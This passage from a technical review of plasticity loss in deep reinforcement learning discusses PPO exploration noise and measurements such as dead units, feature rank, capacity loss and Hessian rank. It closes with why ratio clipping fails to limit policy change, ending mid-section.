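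The last experiment tested adaptation to damage. Grieco and colleagues locked the first joint of arms that had already learned to reach, then trained them for 500 more iterations. In one group, they reset $\sigma$ once, to 1.0. The other groups kept their low $\sigma$ and received an entropy bonus of zero, 0.001 or 0.01, which rewards keeping the policy random. Across 30 seeds in simulation, the arms with the reset had a large advantage and solved the new task within 100 iterations. A stronger entropy bonus also helped.

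They then tested the policies on a real arm with 50 target positions. The reset policy averaged 0.045 on a scale where a perfect reach scores 0.1, and the others averaged between −0.013 and −0.009. The difference is far too large to come from the choice of targets. But they tested only one policy per method on the real arm, the one with the median simulated reward after 100 iterations, so only the simulation results show how much training runs vary. The experiment shows that low noise slows adaptation. However, they did not train a fresh agent with the joint locked, so it remains unclear whether the old network learned any worse than a new one would.

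### Where sigma cannot be the explanation

Grieco and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of the remedies "can be fully explained by the standard deviation alone". The matched run strongly supports this for L2 on Slippery Ant. The support would be stronger with the converse run, in which an agent keeps its L2 penalty but has the shrinking $\sigma$ of plain PPO. If the penalty works only by keeping $\sigma$ from shrinking, that agent should fail. They also did not match $\sigma$ to that of the continual backpropagation agent, or repeat the matched run on the other two walking robots, including the one for which L2 was not enough.

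It is also unclear how the higher noise affected the network, because Grieco and colleagues did not count dead units in the ant's networks or fit those networks to new targets. Plain PPO's network may still have been able to learn and only lacked varied data. Or varied data may have kept the network able to learn, in which case shrinking noise is a cause of plasticity loss rather than an alternative explanation.

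Shrinking policy noise doesn't explain loss of plasticity outside continuous control. The ImageNet network took no actions, yet its performance fell to that of a linear network. DQN and Rainbow choose among a few joystick moves by comparing estimated values, so they have no Gaussian policy whose $\sigma$ could shrink. In Grieco and colleagues' theory, gradients grow as the noise vanishes, but Abbas and colleagues found that these agents' gradients nearly disappeared.

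A weaker version of the argument might still apply to Atari, but it would not explain the state of the network. Rainbow explores through trainable noise in its weights, and training could have reduced that noise too, so that the agent explored less each time it returned to a game. However, the network's loss was large on data already in the replay buffer, and its weights had almost stopped changing, so more exploration would have given it more data that it could not fit. Changing the type of unit restored learning without changing how the agent explored.

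Juliani and Ash's experiments are a closer comparison, because they used PPO itself with discrete actions. A discrete policy computes its action probabilities from scores, one per action. The gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$, which never exceeds 1 and approaches zero as the policy becomes certain, so it cannot diverge. Such a policy can still stop exploring, and a full reset would fix that as well as any damage to the weights. Juliani and Ash also tried resetting only the final layer, which should make the policy nearly random again while leaving the earlier layers unchanged. This failed to solve the problem under all three kinds of change, but several methods that act on weights throughout the network did help.

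Lost exploration and a damaged network can therefore produce the same decline in performance, but a simple test can distinguish them in continuous control. An experimenter can save the agent once it has stopped adapting, make two copies, and reset only the exploration noise $\sigma$ in the first and everything in the second. If the first copy learns the new task as well as the second, the network had kept its plasticity. If it learns less well, the problem is probably in the weights or the optimiser's averages.

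## Measuring the network to find the cause

If restoring the exploration noise does not bring back an agent's ability to learn, the problem is probably in its network or optimiser. Seven measurements help locate it: dead units, pre-activation norm, weight norm, feature rank, capacity loss, gradient size and curvature. The first four need only the weights and a forward pass over a batch of states, so a training program can log them often. The others need gradients, second derivatives or extra training. Unit activity and feature rank can change simply because the agent has begun to visit different states, so it helps to compute the measurements on a fixed set of saved states as well as on the latest batch.

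Dohare and colleagues saw more units die, the weights grow and the features lose rank as their networks lost plasticity, and they treated each change as a partial explanation. Lyle and colleagues then checked whether such links hold across tasks. They trained 128 DQN agents on small tasks, most of which reward the agent for choosing the action that matches an image's label. They compared plasticity with the size and rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the share of inactive features. For each quantity, they found one task where it rose with plasticity and another where it fell as plasticity rose.

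### Dead units

In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the simplest count is the fraction of units that output zero for every state in the batch. For other kinds of unit, Klein and colleagues give a widely used dormancy score. If $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and its layer has $H$ units, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}.$$

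A unit is dormant if its score is no higher than a chosen threshold. In a layer whose units average 0.4, a unit that averages 0.01 scores 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. The score misses units stuck at a high value. For example, a tanh unit with very large inputs outputs almost exactly 1 in every state, so it gets a high score even though its slope is nearly zero. The standard deviation of each unit's output over the batch detects both kinds of unit.

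The gradient on a weight leading into a unit is proportional to the unit's slope, and the gradient on a weight leading out of it is proportional to its output. A ReLU that outputs zero for every input also has zero slope, so neither set of weights changes. The unit can become active again only if new data or changes in earlier layers make its input positive.

However, a network can lose plasticity without dead units. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 1,280 images of handwritten digits and shuffled the labels every 200 epochs. Some networks used leaky ReLUs, which let through a small fraction of any negative input, so their slope is never zero. These networks also lost plasticity, and their error eventually exceeded that of a network with no nonlinear units, as did the error of the ordinary ReLU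 networks.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that a unit's output is the wrong thing to measure. Their score, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score but replaces $|h_i(x)|$ with $|\partial L/\partial h_i|$, the sensitivity of the loss to the unit's output. They point to three features of modern networks that make outputs misleading:

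- Where two branches of a network merge, the combined output does not reveal what each branch contributed.
- A leaky ReLU with an output near zero may still be learning.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's pre-activations to a common mean and variance, weakens the link between a unit's output and its role.

They tested this on a simulated dog learning to walk, using a network with merging branches and layer normalisation. Resetting units with low outputs replaced many that still received large gradients and missed many that received small ones. On simple networks, choosing units by gradient worked about as well as choosing them by output, so the gradient score matters mainly for complex architectures.

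The GraMa formula, as written, can miss a dead ReLU because it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output. That gradient may be nonzero even though the unit's zero slope stops any gradient from reaching its incoming weights. Taking the gradient with respect to the pre-activation avoids this, because that gradient includes the slope. Both scores also divide by the layer's average, so if every gradient in a layer shrank a thousandfold, no GraMa score would change. The absolute size of the gradients therefore needs to be logged separately.

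### Pre-activation norm

The pre-activation norm is the average length of the vector $z(x)$ of pre-activations in the last hidden layer, over a batch of $N$ states:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \|z(x_n)\|_2.$$

A steady rise can be an early warning of dead units. Klein and colleagues describe how units die after a task changes. The network first has to unlearn its old predictions, and the gradients that do this can push a unit's pre-activations in the same direction for every input. A ReLU dies if its pre-activations all become negative. If they all become positive, it acts as a linear unit, so the network loses one of its nonlinearities.

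The norm doesn't show whether either of these is happening. Logging each unit's mean pre-activation divided by its standard deviation is more informative. A ReLU whose mean lies five standard deviations below zero is dead for nearly all inputs, and one whose mean lies five above zero is nearly linear.

Layer normalisation fixes the mean and variance of the pre-activations, so it would prevent loss of plasticity if a shift in pre-activations were the only cause. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* found that networks with layer normalisation still adapted less well to new tasks after training on targets of large magnitude. This matters for critics, because the returns they predict grow as the agent improves. According to Klein and colleagues, networks tend to encode a large average target in their weights instead of in the output bias, and a few directions in the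 features then dominate the rest.

### Weight norm

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, $\|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \theta_j^2}$. It takes very little compute, and logging it for each layer shows which layers' weights are growing.

Growing weights can slow learning. Suppose layer normalisation follows a layer whose weights grow by a factor $c$. The normalisation removes the factor, so the normalised outputs stay the same, but the gradient on those weights becomes $c$ times smaller. Each gradient descent step is then $c$ times smaller while the weights are $c$ times larger, so the relative change in the weights, or effective learning rate, falls by a factor of $c^2$. If the weights grow tenfold, it falls a hundredfold. With Adam it falls about tenfold, because Adam's steps hardly depend on the scale of the gradient.

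Without normalisation, weight growth often has the opposite effect. Larger weights amplify the signals and gradients that pass through them, which Klein and colleagues associate with unstable training, saturated units and a sharper loss surface. The same measured growth can therefore be a reason to raise the learning rate in one network and lower it in another.

Weight growth is not a reliable sign of plasticity loss. In the DQN experiments by Lyle and colleagues, larger weights were associated with greater plasticity loss when the images were colour photographs, but with slightly less when they were handwritten digits. Plasticity loss can also occur without weight growth. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* describes a network in which weight decay kept the weight norm under control, but shifts in the pre-activations still degraded performance.

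### Feature rank

Feature rank is computed from a matrix $\Phi$ that holds the network's features for $N$ states, with one row per state and one column per unit. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much the features extend in each independent direction. $N$ should be larger than the number of units, since the rank cannot exceed either number.

The approximate rank is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the total squared singular values:

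$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2} \ge 0.99\right\}.$$

The entropy-based effective rank needs no threshold. It turns the singular values into shares $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ and takes

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right),$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The table works through an example with singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.1.

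| Singular value | Share of the sum, $p_i$ | $-p_i \log p_i$ | Cumulative share of the sum | Cumulative share of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.709 | 0.244 | 0.709 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.329 | 0.922 | 0.991 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.188 | 0.993 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 1 | 1 |

Two directions are enough to exceed 99% of the sum of the squares, so the approximate rank is 2. The third column adds up to 0.796, so the effective rank is $e^{0.796}$, or about 2.2. Klein and colleagues give another common version of the approximate rank, which applies the 99% threshold to the singular values rather than their squares and needs three directions here. Ranks are therefore comparable only when they are computed with the same formula.

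Low feature rank could harm learning because the network gives similar features to dissimilar states, which makes it hard for the output layer to assign them different values. Moalla and colleagues linked falling feature rank to performance collapse in PPO. Klein and colleagues' survey suggests that rank is most informative when it is very low. In agents trained on fixed datasets, a collapse to a very small rank reliably identified those that had failed to fit their data, but at higher ranks the link depended on the learning rate and the type of unit.

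Networks can also lose feature rank without losing plasticity, as tanh networks did in Lewandowski and colleagues' digit experiment. Conversely, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can have nearly full rank and be unable to learn anything. In their first construction, illustrated here with 100 inputs, the hidden layer gives 98 inputs a separate feature each and outputs zero for the other two. All the output weights are also zero. Every measure of feature rank is 98 out of a possible 100. The new task requires a change only on the last two inputs, but because their features and the output weights are all zero, gradient descent never changes the weights. A sufficiently wide random network would, with high probability, remove almost all of the error in a single step.

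This example is artificial, but Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, found a high rank without a matching benefit in a realistic setting. They used PPO to train a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and doubled the epochs per batch from five to ten. Over five seeds per configuration, feature rank had risen in every architecture after 1,000 iterations. It rose by about 25% in SimBa, an architecture with layer normalisation and residual connections (which add a block's input to its output), but the reward for the robot's gait did not improve.

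Tommaselli and colleagues also measured the rank of the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the observation. This rank is the number of independent ways in which the robot's actions respond to what it senses. It barely changed overall, so the extra directions in the features apparently did not give the policy a wider range of responses. The researchers compared rank with reward, not with the ability to fit new targets, so their result is better evidence against using rank to judge a policy than against using it to judge plasticity. They also adapted the learning rate to keep the KL divergence near 0.01, which may have offset some of the effect of the additional epochs.

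### Capacity loss

Capacity loss comes closest to measuring plasticity itself. Lyle and colleagues paused training every 5,000 steps, copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on new targets, using the same type of optimiser as in the main training. The remaining error is the capacity loss. They averaged it over ten random target functions of the form

$$g(x) = a + \sin\left(10^5 f(x;\omega_0)\right),$$

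where $f(x;\omega_0)$ is the output of a newly initialised network. The factor of $10^5$ makes the sine oscillate so quickly that even similar states receive unrelated targets. A fresh network trained on the same targets provides the baseline.

The offset $a$ is the trained network's current average prediction. Without it, a critic that predicts returns of around 500 would first have to lower all its predictions to between −1 and 1, where a fresh network would start. The critic would then look less plastic than the fresh network even if it could learn new distinctions just as well.

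The step limit matters too. Lyle and colleagues plotted the error during these tests and found that networks from later in training were still improving, but more slowly and erratically than earlier ones. The measured loss of plasticity might therefore have been smaller in a longer test and larger in a shorter one.

How well a network fits random targets may also be a poor predictor of how well it will learn the next real task. In Wang and colleagues' construction, the network cannot learn a change on two particular inputs but could learn many other changes. Averaging over random targets would make the failure look mild, even though the network would make no progress on its actual task. When the next task is available, it makes sense to test on that as well.

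The test takes a lot of compute, since ten runs of 2,000 steps add 20,000 steps of testing for every 5,000 steps of training. For a large agent, it is more practical to save checkpoints and test only those from around the time the other measurements change.

### Gradient size

The usual measure of gradient size is the length of the gradient vector, $\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2$. A few large entries can dominate it, so Klein and colleagues also mention the sum of absolute values and the share of nonzero entries. A small gradient might only mean that the network has fitted its data, but it is more worrying if the gradient vanishes while the loss stays high, as in the Atari agents that Abbas and colleagues examined.

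Large gradients do not guarantee plasticity either. In the digit experiment, the updates in the leaky ReLU networks kept growing as the networks lost plasticity. Wang and colleagues suggest a measure called optimisation readiness, which combines the strength of the gradient on the new task with its reliability. They prove that it gives a lower bound on the improvement from one gradient step if the loss is smooth enough. On two supervised benchmarks, it ranked checkpoints by their ability to learn more accurately than measures that ignore the new labels did.

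Adam can turn a healthy gradient into a damaging step because its running averages of the gradient and squared gradient become stale when the task changes. Suppose the gradient on a weight has been close to zero for a long time and then jumps to a new constant value. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, and the steps peak at about 6.6 times roughly a dozen steps later. With both decay rates at 0.99, the first step is a tenth of the learning rate, and later steps never exceed the learning rate.

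Lyle and colleagues produced this failure by training a network to memorise random labels for digits and then changing the labels. With its default settings, Adam diverged and left most of the ReLUs saturated. The network avoided this when they made Adam's running average of squared gradients adapt faster and increased the small constant in the denominator, so the optimiser's settings caused the dead units in this experiment. One can check another agent for the same problem by logging the largest step, relative to the learning rate, just after each task change.

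Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, propose that gradients shrink for a different reason, the growth of the replay buffer. After $k$ episodes, the newest episode makes up only $1/k$ of the data. If the network has already minimised its loss on the older data, those data contribute no gradient at first. The gradient at the start of the next round is then

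$$\frac{1}{k}\,(\text{gradient on the newest episode}) + (\text{effect of changed targets}).$$

They argue that the shrinking first term can leave the network stuck near saddle points, where the loss surface is nearly flat. Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, draws recent data more often. A sample collected $\text{age}_i$ steps ago gets the weight

$$w_i = \max\left(w_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{\text{age}_i}{T}\right),$$

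and the chance of drawing it is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. If $T$ is the age of the oldest sample and $w_{\min}$ is close to zero, the average weight is about one half, so the agent draws the newest samples about twice as often as it would under uniform sampling. A smaller $T$ favours them more. The method improved three off-policy algorithms (TD3, Double DQN and SAC) on simulated robots and Atari games.

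The theory behind it is less convincing as an account of plasticity loss. The $1/k$ decay dominates only when the targets stay fixed, as they do at the last step of an episode. Replay buffers also have a maximum size, which stops the decay once they are full. The formula describes how little the new data count in the loss, not how well the network could fit them. The method may therefore help because recent data are more relevant to the current policy. The method does not carry over to PPO, which discards each batch after using it.

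### Curvature at the start of a task

The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss surface in independent directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and a program can estimate it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$ without storing the matrix. The rank of $H$ is the number of directions with appreciable curvature.

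Lewandowski and colleagues estimate the rank of the Hessian $H$ from the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_m$ of $m$ individual samples, using the approximation $H \approx \sum_i g_i g_i^\top$. The $m \times m$ matrix of inner products $g_i^\top g_j$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as this sum, so 256 samples need only a 256 × 256 matrix, however large the network is. The estimate cannot exceed $m$, so only its change over training is informative. They measure the rank just after a task change, using the new data and the old weights.

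Lyle and colleagues found evidence that gradient descent itself makes the loss surface harder to navigate. They compared a network in training with a copy that took random steps of the same size. Sharpness grew in both, but much faster in the trained network, so distance from initialisation could not explain all of the increase. But sharpness does not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which an optimiser designed to find flat regions greatly reduced sharpness, but periodic resets scored higher despite leaving much higher curvature.

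Lewandowski and colleagues instead attribute plasticity loss to a fall in the Hessian's rank, which coincided with the loss on all their benchmarks. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, developed this idea further. In a network trained on a sequence of ImageNet tasks, the Hessian had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By task 300, most had collapsed towards zero, leaving only a few isolated ones.

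Their theory explains why small eigenvalues would matter. They study a simplified network whose output is linear in its trainable weights. The matrix $G$ contains the inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs, and for squared error it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a standard approximation of the Hessian. If $r_0$ is the vector of errors at the start of a task, then after $K$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ the errors are

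$$r_K = (I - \eta G)^K r_0.$$

The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$. To reduce it to a fraction $\gamma$ of its initial size, the eigenvalue must be at least

$$\epsilon = \frac{1-\gamma^{1/K}}{\eta} \approx \frac{-\log\gamma}{\eta K}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, removing 99.9% of an error in 1,000 steps requires an eigenvalue of about 0.69. With an eigenvalue of 0.01, about 90% of the error remains. Prakash and colleagues call the number of eigenvalues above the threshold the $\epsilon$-rank. Unless the initial error is already small, training can succeed only if nearly all of it lies in the span of the corresponding eigenvectors.

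This condition also explains why counting directions can be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' example, $G$ has rank 98 out of 100, so the curvature seems healthy, but the network learns nothing because the entire error lies in the remaining two directions.

To test their account, Prakash and colleagues added two penalties to the loss, one on large weights (L2) and one on low effective feature rank. The combination kept the Hessian's eigenvalues spread out and preserved plasticity on three image benchmarks and Slippery Ant. The rank penalty alone failed on all four, while L2 alone failed only on the ImageNet tasks, even though Dohare and colleagues had found that it preserved plasticity in their version of that benchmark.

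Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their causal claim is empirical. The penalties act on the weights and features, so they could preserve plasticity in some other way and keep the eigenvalues spread out as a by-product. Grieco and colleagues found that on Slippery Ant, an L2 penalty can also help by keeping the policy's exploration noise from collapsing. The theory does not yet cover reinforcement learning, where the policy and the value function keep changing the loss.

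### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

None of these accounts fully explains why further training doesn't repair the damage. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, looked for regions of weight space that act as traps. At every point of such a region $\mathcal{M}$, the gradient lies along the region and has no component leading out of it:

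$$\nabla L(\theta) \in T_\theta\mathcal{M} \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $T_\theta\mathcal{M}$ is the set of directions that stay within the region. If the region is flat, finite gradient steps cannot leave it either.

They proved that two kinds of unit create such regions. Frozen units have zero slope for every input, so their incoming weights never change. Cloned units duplicate one another. In the simplest case, two units have identical incoming and identical outgoing weights. They produce the same output, receive the same error signal and make the same update, so they stay identical whatever the data. The proof also covers groups of units whose individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of weights match. Momentum and Adam do not separate the clones if their running averages are also identical, but weight decay can break some of these symmetries.

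To demonstrate the trap, Joudaki and colleagues trained a small network, built a wider one by copying its units and continued training both. Under stochastic gradient descent, the wider network stayed limited to what the small one could represent. Adding noise 1% the size of the gradient to a single step was enough to start an escape. Dropout, which randomly silences units, also made the copied units diverge. Vision transformers escaped after a small disturbance too, but did not move far.

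Real networks rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Random initialisation almost never produces perfect clones, and a ReLU can unfreeze if earlier layers change its inputs. The theorem also doesn't show whether ordinary training brings a network close to these regions and keeps it there. Joudaki and colleagues found that dead or duplicate units became more common as accuracy fell over 40 image tasks. They suggest that duplicates arise because good training on a fixed dataset compresses the features of each class, which makes units more alike. They leave open how stable the regions are, but escape was easy in their simplest networks, which suggests that some of the regions are weak traps.

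You can find clones by computing the correlation between the outputs of each pair of units in a layer and counting the pairs with a correlation close to 1. Dormancy scores will not reveal clones, because every clone may be fully active.

### Changing one suspected cause at a time

A measured property of the network that worsens as plasticity falls may cause the loss, result from it, or share a cause with it. To find out which, researchers can save the network once it has lost plasticity, make several copies, and change one suspected cause in each. The best changes leave the network's outputs unchanged, so every copy starts with the same behaviour.

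| Suspected cause | Change to the copy | Effect on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stale Adam averages | Restart the optimiser and keep the weights | None |
| Dead ReLUs | Draw new incoming weights and set the outgoing weights to zero | None on the states where the units were dead |
| Large weights before layer normalisation | Divide that layer's weights and biases by a constant | Almost none |
| Cloned units | Add a little noise to the weights | Small |

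The next step is to train each copy on the same new targets, along with an unchanged copy and a fresh network, and compare their capacity loss. If restarting the optimiser closes most of the gap to the fresh network, the stale averages were the main problem. If the suspect measurement returns to normal but the capacity loss stays high, the property it measures was at most a small part of the cause.

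Lewandowski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on feature rank, though during training instead of on saved copies. They penalized the difference between the largest and smallest squared singular values of the features, $\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_d^2$, in leaky ReLU networks. The penalty raised the feature rank, but the networks still lost plasticity, so low feature rank was at most a symptom on the problem they tested. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, rank and error both rose.

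A successful remedy is harder to interpret because most remedies change several things at once. Continual backpropagation replaces little-used units and also introduces small weights and randomness. When Joudaki and colleagues switched a failing network to continual backpropagation halfway through a run of 5 million samples, the feature rank rose and the error fell. This shows that the damage was reversible, but not whether the replaced units, the small weights or the randomness reversed it.

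Dismissing a cause because one experiment found no effect is also risky. Lyle and colleagues ruled out any quantity whose correlation with plasticity changed sign between tasks, but a real cause can fail that test if another cause is stronger in some tasks. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* argues that shifting pre-activations, growing weights and dead units can each do damage independently. If two of these are present, fixing only one may achieve little, so it is worth testing a copy of the network with both fixed before ruling out either.

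## Limiting how far the policy's outputs move, and why this fails

PPO is designed to limit how far each update moves the policy, but its updates often go well past that limit, and they go furthest when the network's features have collapsed. If large policy changes damage the network, relying on the limit or tightening it is therefore an unreliable remedy.

### What the clip leaves free

The clip acts on one sample at a time. A sample loses its gradient only when its probability ratio has passed a limit in the direction that its advantage favours. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, worked out exactly what this does. They proved that the clipped objective has the same gradient as an objective with a KL penalty whose strength $\beta$ differs from sample to sample. The penalty changes a sample's effective advantage from $\hat A$ to

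$$\hat A + \frac{\beta}{r},$$

where $r$ is the sample's ratio. For samples that the clip silences, $\beta = -r\hat A$, so the effective advantage is zero. For all others, $\beta = 0$. On five simulated robots, the two objectives produced indistinguishable learning curves.

The clip therefore stops a sample whose gradient it has zeroed from moving its own ratio any further, but it doesn't bring the ratio back. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises PPO for lacking this correction.

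Other samples can still move a silenced sample's ratio, because all samples share the network's weights. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, gave the condition for this. Let $\nabla L$ be the gradient of the objective over the whole batch and $\nabla r_t$ the gradient of the silenced sample's ratio. A small enough step along $\nabla L$ pushes that ratio further out whenever

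$$\langle \nabla L, \nabla r_t \rangle\, \hat A_t > 0.$$

The remaining samples can push the weights in roughly the same direction as the clipped sample's gradient would have. In a count over a million samples, Wang and colleagues found that this happened 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Momentum can have the same effect, because the optimiser keeps moving the weights in directions it accumulated before the clip took effect.

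*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the clip has no effect on the first step on each batch, so the size of that step depends only on the optimiser and the steepness of the objective. If the learning rate is high enough, that step can move many ratios past the limit before the clip takes effect.

The clip also applies only to actions that the agent took. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the probabilities of the other actions can drift out of the trust region. Suppose a policy has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the agent took the first. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the sampled action's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.2, or 120 times TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. Wang and colleagues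 proved that, for Gaussian policies and for discrete policies with at least three actions, the KL divergence at a state can be arbitrarily large even if the sampled action's ratio stays within the clip range.

### Ratios beyond the limit in practice

Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a simulated humanoid and found that the largest ratio in each update was consistently above the clip limit. The average KL divergence nevertheless stayed below 0.07, the bound they used for TRPO on this task. Large changes on a few samples can have little effect on the average.

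Wang and colleagues found maximum ratios above 4 on all six of their simulated robotics tasks, even though the upper limit was 1.2. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were out of range at the end of an update. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar spread on the simulated ant. With a clip range of 0.1, which gave the best performance, the ratios ran from about 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate decayed to zero over training. The ratios also grew as the number of epochs per batch increased.

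These agents learned well, so exceeding the limit does not in itself ruin a policy. Researchers disagree about how much the clip contributes. Engstrom and colleagues removed it, retuned the other settings and lost little reward on two of three tasks:

| Task | Reward with clipping | Reward without clipping | Policy learning rate with clipping | Policy learning rate without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
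| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the clip or widening its range to 0.6 made agents fail on every task. Learning rates may partly explain the difference. On all three tasks, the best agents without clipping had policy learning rates five to eight times lower than those with it, so smaller steps may have limited the policy's movement as the clip would have.

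The limit can be made stricter. Wang and colleagues reversed the slope of the objective outside the clip range, so that the gradient would pull a ratio back when it had gone too far. This reduced the share of ratios out of range. Another version penalises the KL divergence when it, rather than the ratio, exceeds a threshold. Over the last 40% of training, this version's average reward was 4,085 on Walker2d, against 3,276 for ordinary PPO, and 3,264 on Hopper, against 2,849. Sun and colleagues dropped the clip and instead stopped training on a batch once the average distance of the ratios from 1 passed a threshold. Their method also outperformed PPO on many control tasks.

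Better enforcement can thus improve ordinary learning, but most of Wang and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show whether it preserves plasticity. Those runs lasted a million steps, while the PPO agents that Dohare and colleagues trained with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps before they collapsed.

### PPO agents whose features collapse

Moalla and colleagues looked for a link between the clip's failures and the state of the network. They trained PPO on six Atari games and on four simulated bodies from the MuJoCo physics engine: an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a humanoid. They used ReLUs for Atari and tried both tanh units and ReLUs on each MuJoCo body. The actor and critic had separate networks without normalisation layers. Training lasted 100 million frames on Atari and 5 million on MuJoCo, with five seeds per setting.

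To strengthen the non-stationarity, they increased the number of epochs per batch from 4 to 6 and 8 on Atari, and from 10 to 15 and 20 on MuJoCo. They had also tried varying the clip range, but wider ranges did not consistently hasten or delay collapse.

The norm of the policy network's pre-activations rose on every task. The feature rank fell in five of the six Atari games and in seven of the eight MuJoCo combinations. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four MuJoCo bodies. With more epochs, the norm grew faster, the rank fell faster, and performance collapsed sooner. In the game Phoenix, performance collapsed even with the standard four epochs when training continued to 200 million steps.

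In Phoenix, the critic's features still had a high rank when the policy collapsed, so a failing critic was probably not the cause. But in Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, the critic's rank collapsed before the policy's.

The collapsed Atari policies were close to uniform, unlike the familiar failure in which a policy becomes nearly deterministic too early and stops exploring. Almost every unit in the last hidden layer had died, so the output layer received a vector of zeros and its biases alone determined the action probabilities, which were the same in every state. High entropy usually means that an agent is still exploring, so this failure could look healthy in a training log that records only the average entropy. Measuring how much the action probabilities vary from state to state reveals the failure, because that variation falls to zero.

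The probability ratios became extreme around the same time. Moalla and colleagues averaged the ratios below the lower clip limit and found that this average dropped far below the limit as the features collapsed. In the MuJoCo runs, ratios went towards zero and infinity before the collapse, and the researchers had to limit the averages to between $10^{-12}$ and $10^{12}$ to summarise them. The policy's gain on the PPO objective from each batch shrank towards zero and its capacity loss rose sharply, so a collapsed policy could no longer recover through training.

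They also compared the lowest ratios in each run with the state of the features at the time. They found no significant relationship when the features were rich, but the ratios were clearly lower when the features were poor. On Atari, this change came at a feature rank below about ten, in a layer of 512 units.

Moalla and colleagues say that the connection between features, trust region and performance holds mainly near collapse, not necessarily throughout training. They add that features deteriorate gradually long before collapse, so a remedy should start early.

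Moalla and colleagues changed the number of epochs to vary non-stationarity, but extra epochs also add gradient steps on the same batch, which Sun and colleagues found to push ratios further from 1. Either effect could explain why collapse came earlier with more epochs. An experiment could separate them by adding epochs while stopping each update at the same average ratio deviation.

### Two states and one live feature

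Why would poor features make the clip fail? Moalla and colleagues isolate the mechanism in a network with a single live feature, two states $x$ and $y$, and two actions. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the feature has constant values $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$. The output layer has one weight per action, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and no biases. Each action's score is its weight times the feature, and a softmax over the two scores gives the first action the probability

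$$\pi(a_1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d\,\phi(s)}}, \qquad d = \theta_1 - \theta_2.$$

Only the difference $d$ matters, so one number controls the policy in both states. The odds of the first action, its probability divided by that of the second, are $e^{d\,\phi(s)}$. If $\phi(y) = \alpha\,\phi(x)$, then

$$\text{odds at } y = (\text{odds at } x)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the batch contains the first action in both states, with the same positive advantage. Let $\phi(x) = 1$, $\phi(y) = 2$ and $d = 0$, so both probabilities start at 0.5. With a clip range of 0.2, neither should rise above 0.6.

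Both samples push $d$ upwards. The probability at $y$ reaches 0.6 first, when the probability at $x$ is only 0.55, and the clip then removes the gradient from $y$'s sample. But the sample from $x$ still has a gradient, so it keeps raising $d$ until the probability at $x$ also reaches 0.6. The odds at $x$ are then $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, so the odds at $y$ are $1.5^2 = 2.25$. This puts the probability at $y$ at $2.25/3.25$, or about 0.69, and its ratio at 1.38, above the limit of 1.2.

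The clip worked as designed on each sample, but the policy at $y$ still moved almost twice as far as it should have. The table shows the outcome at $y$ for other values of $\alpha$ when updates on $x$ bring the probability at $x$ to 0.6.

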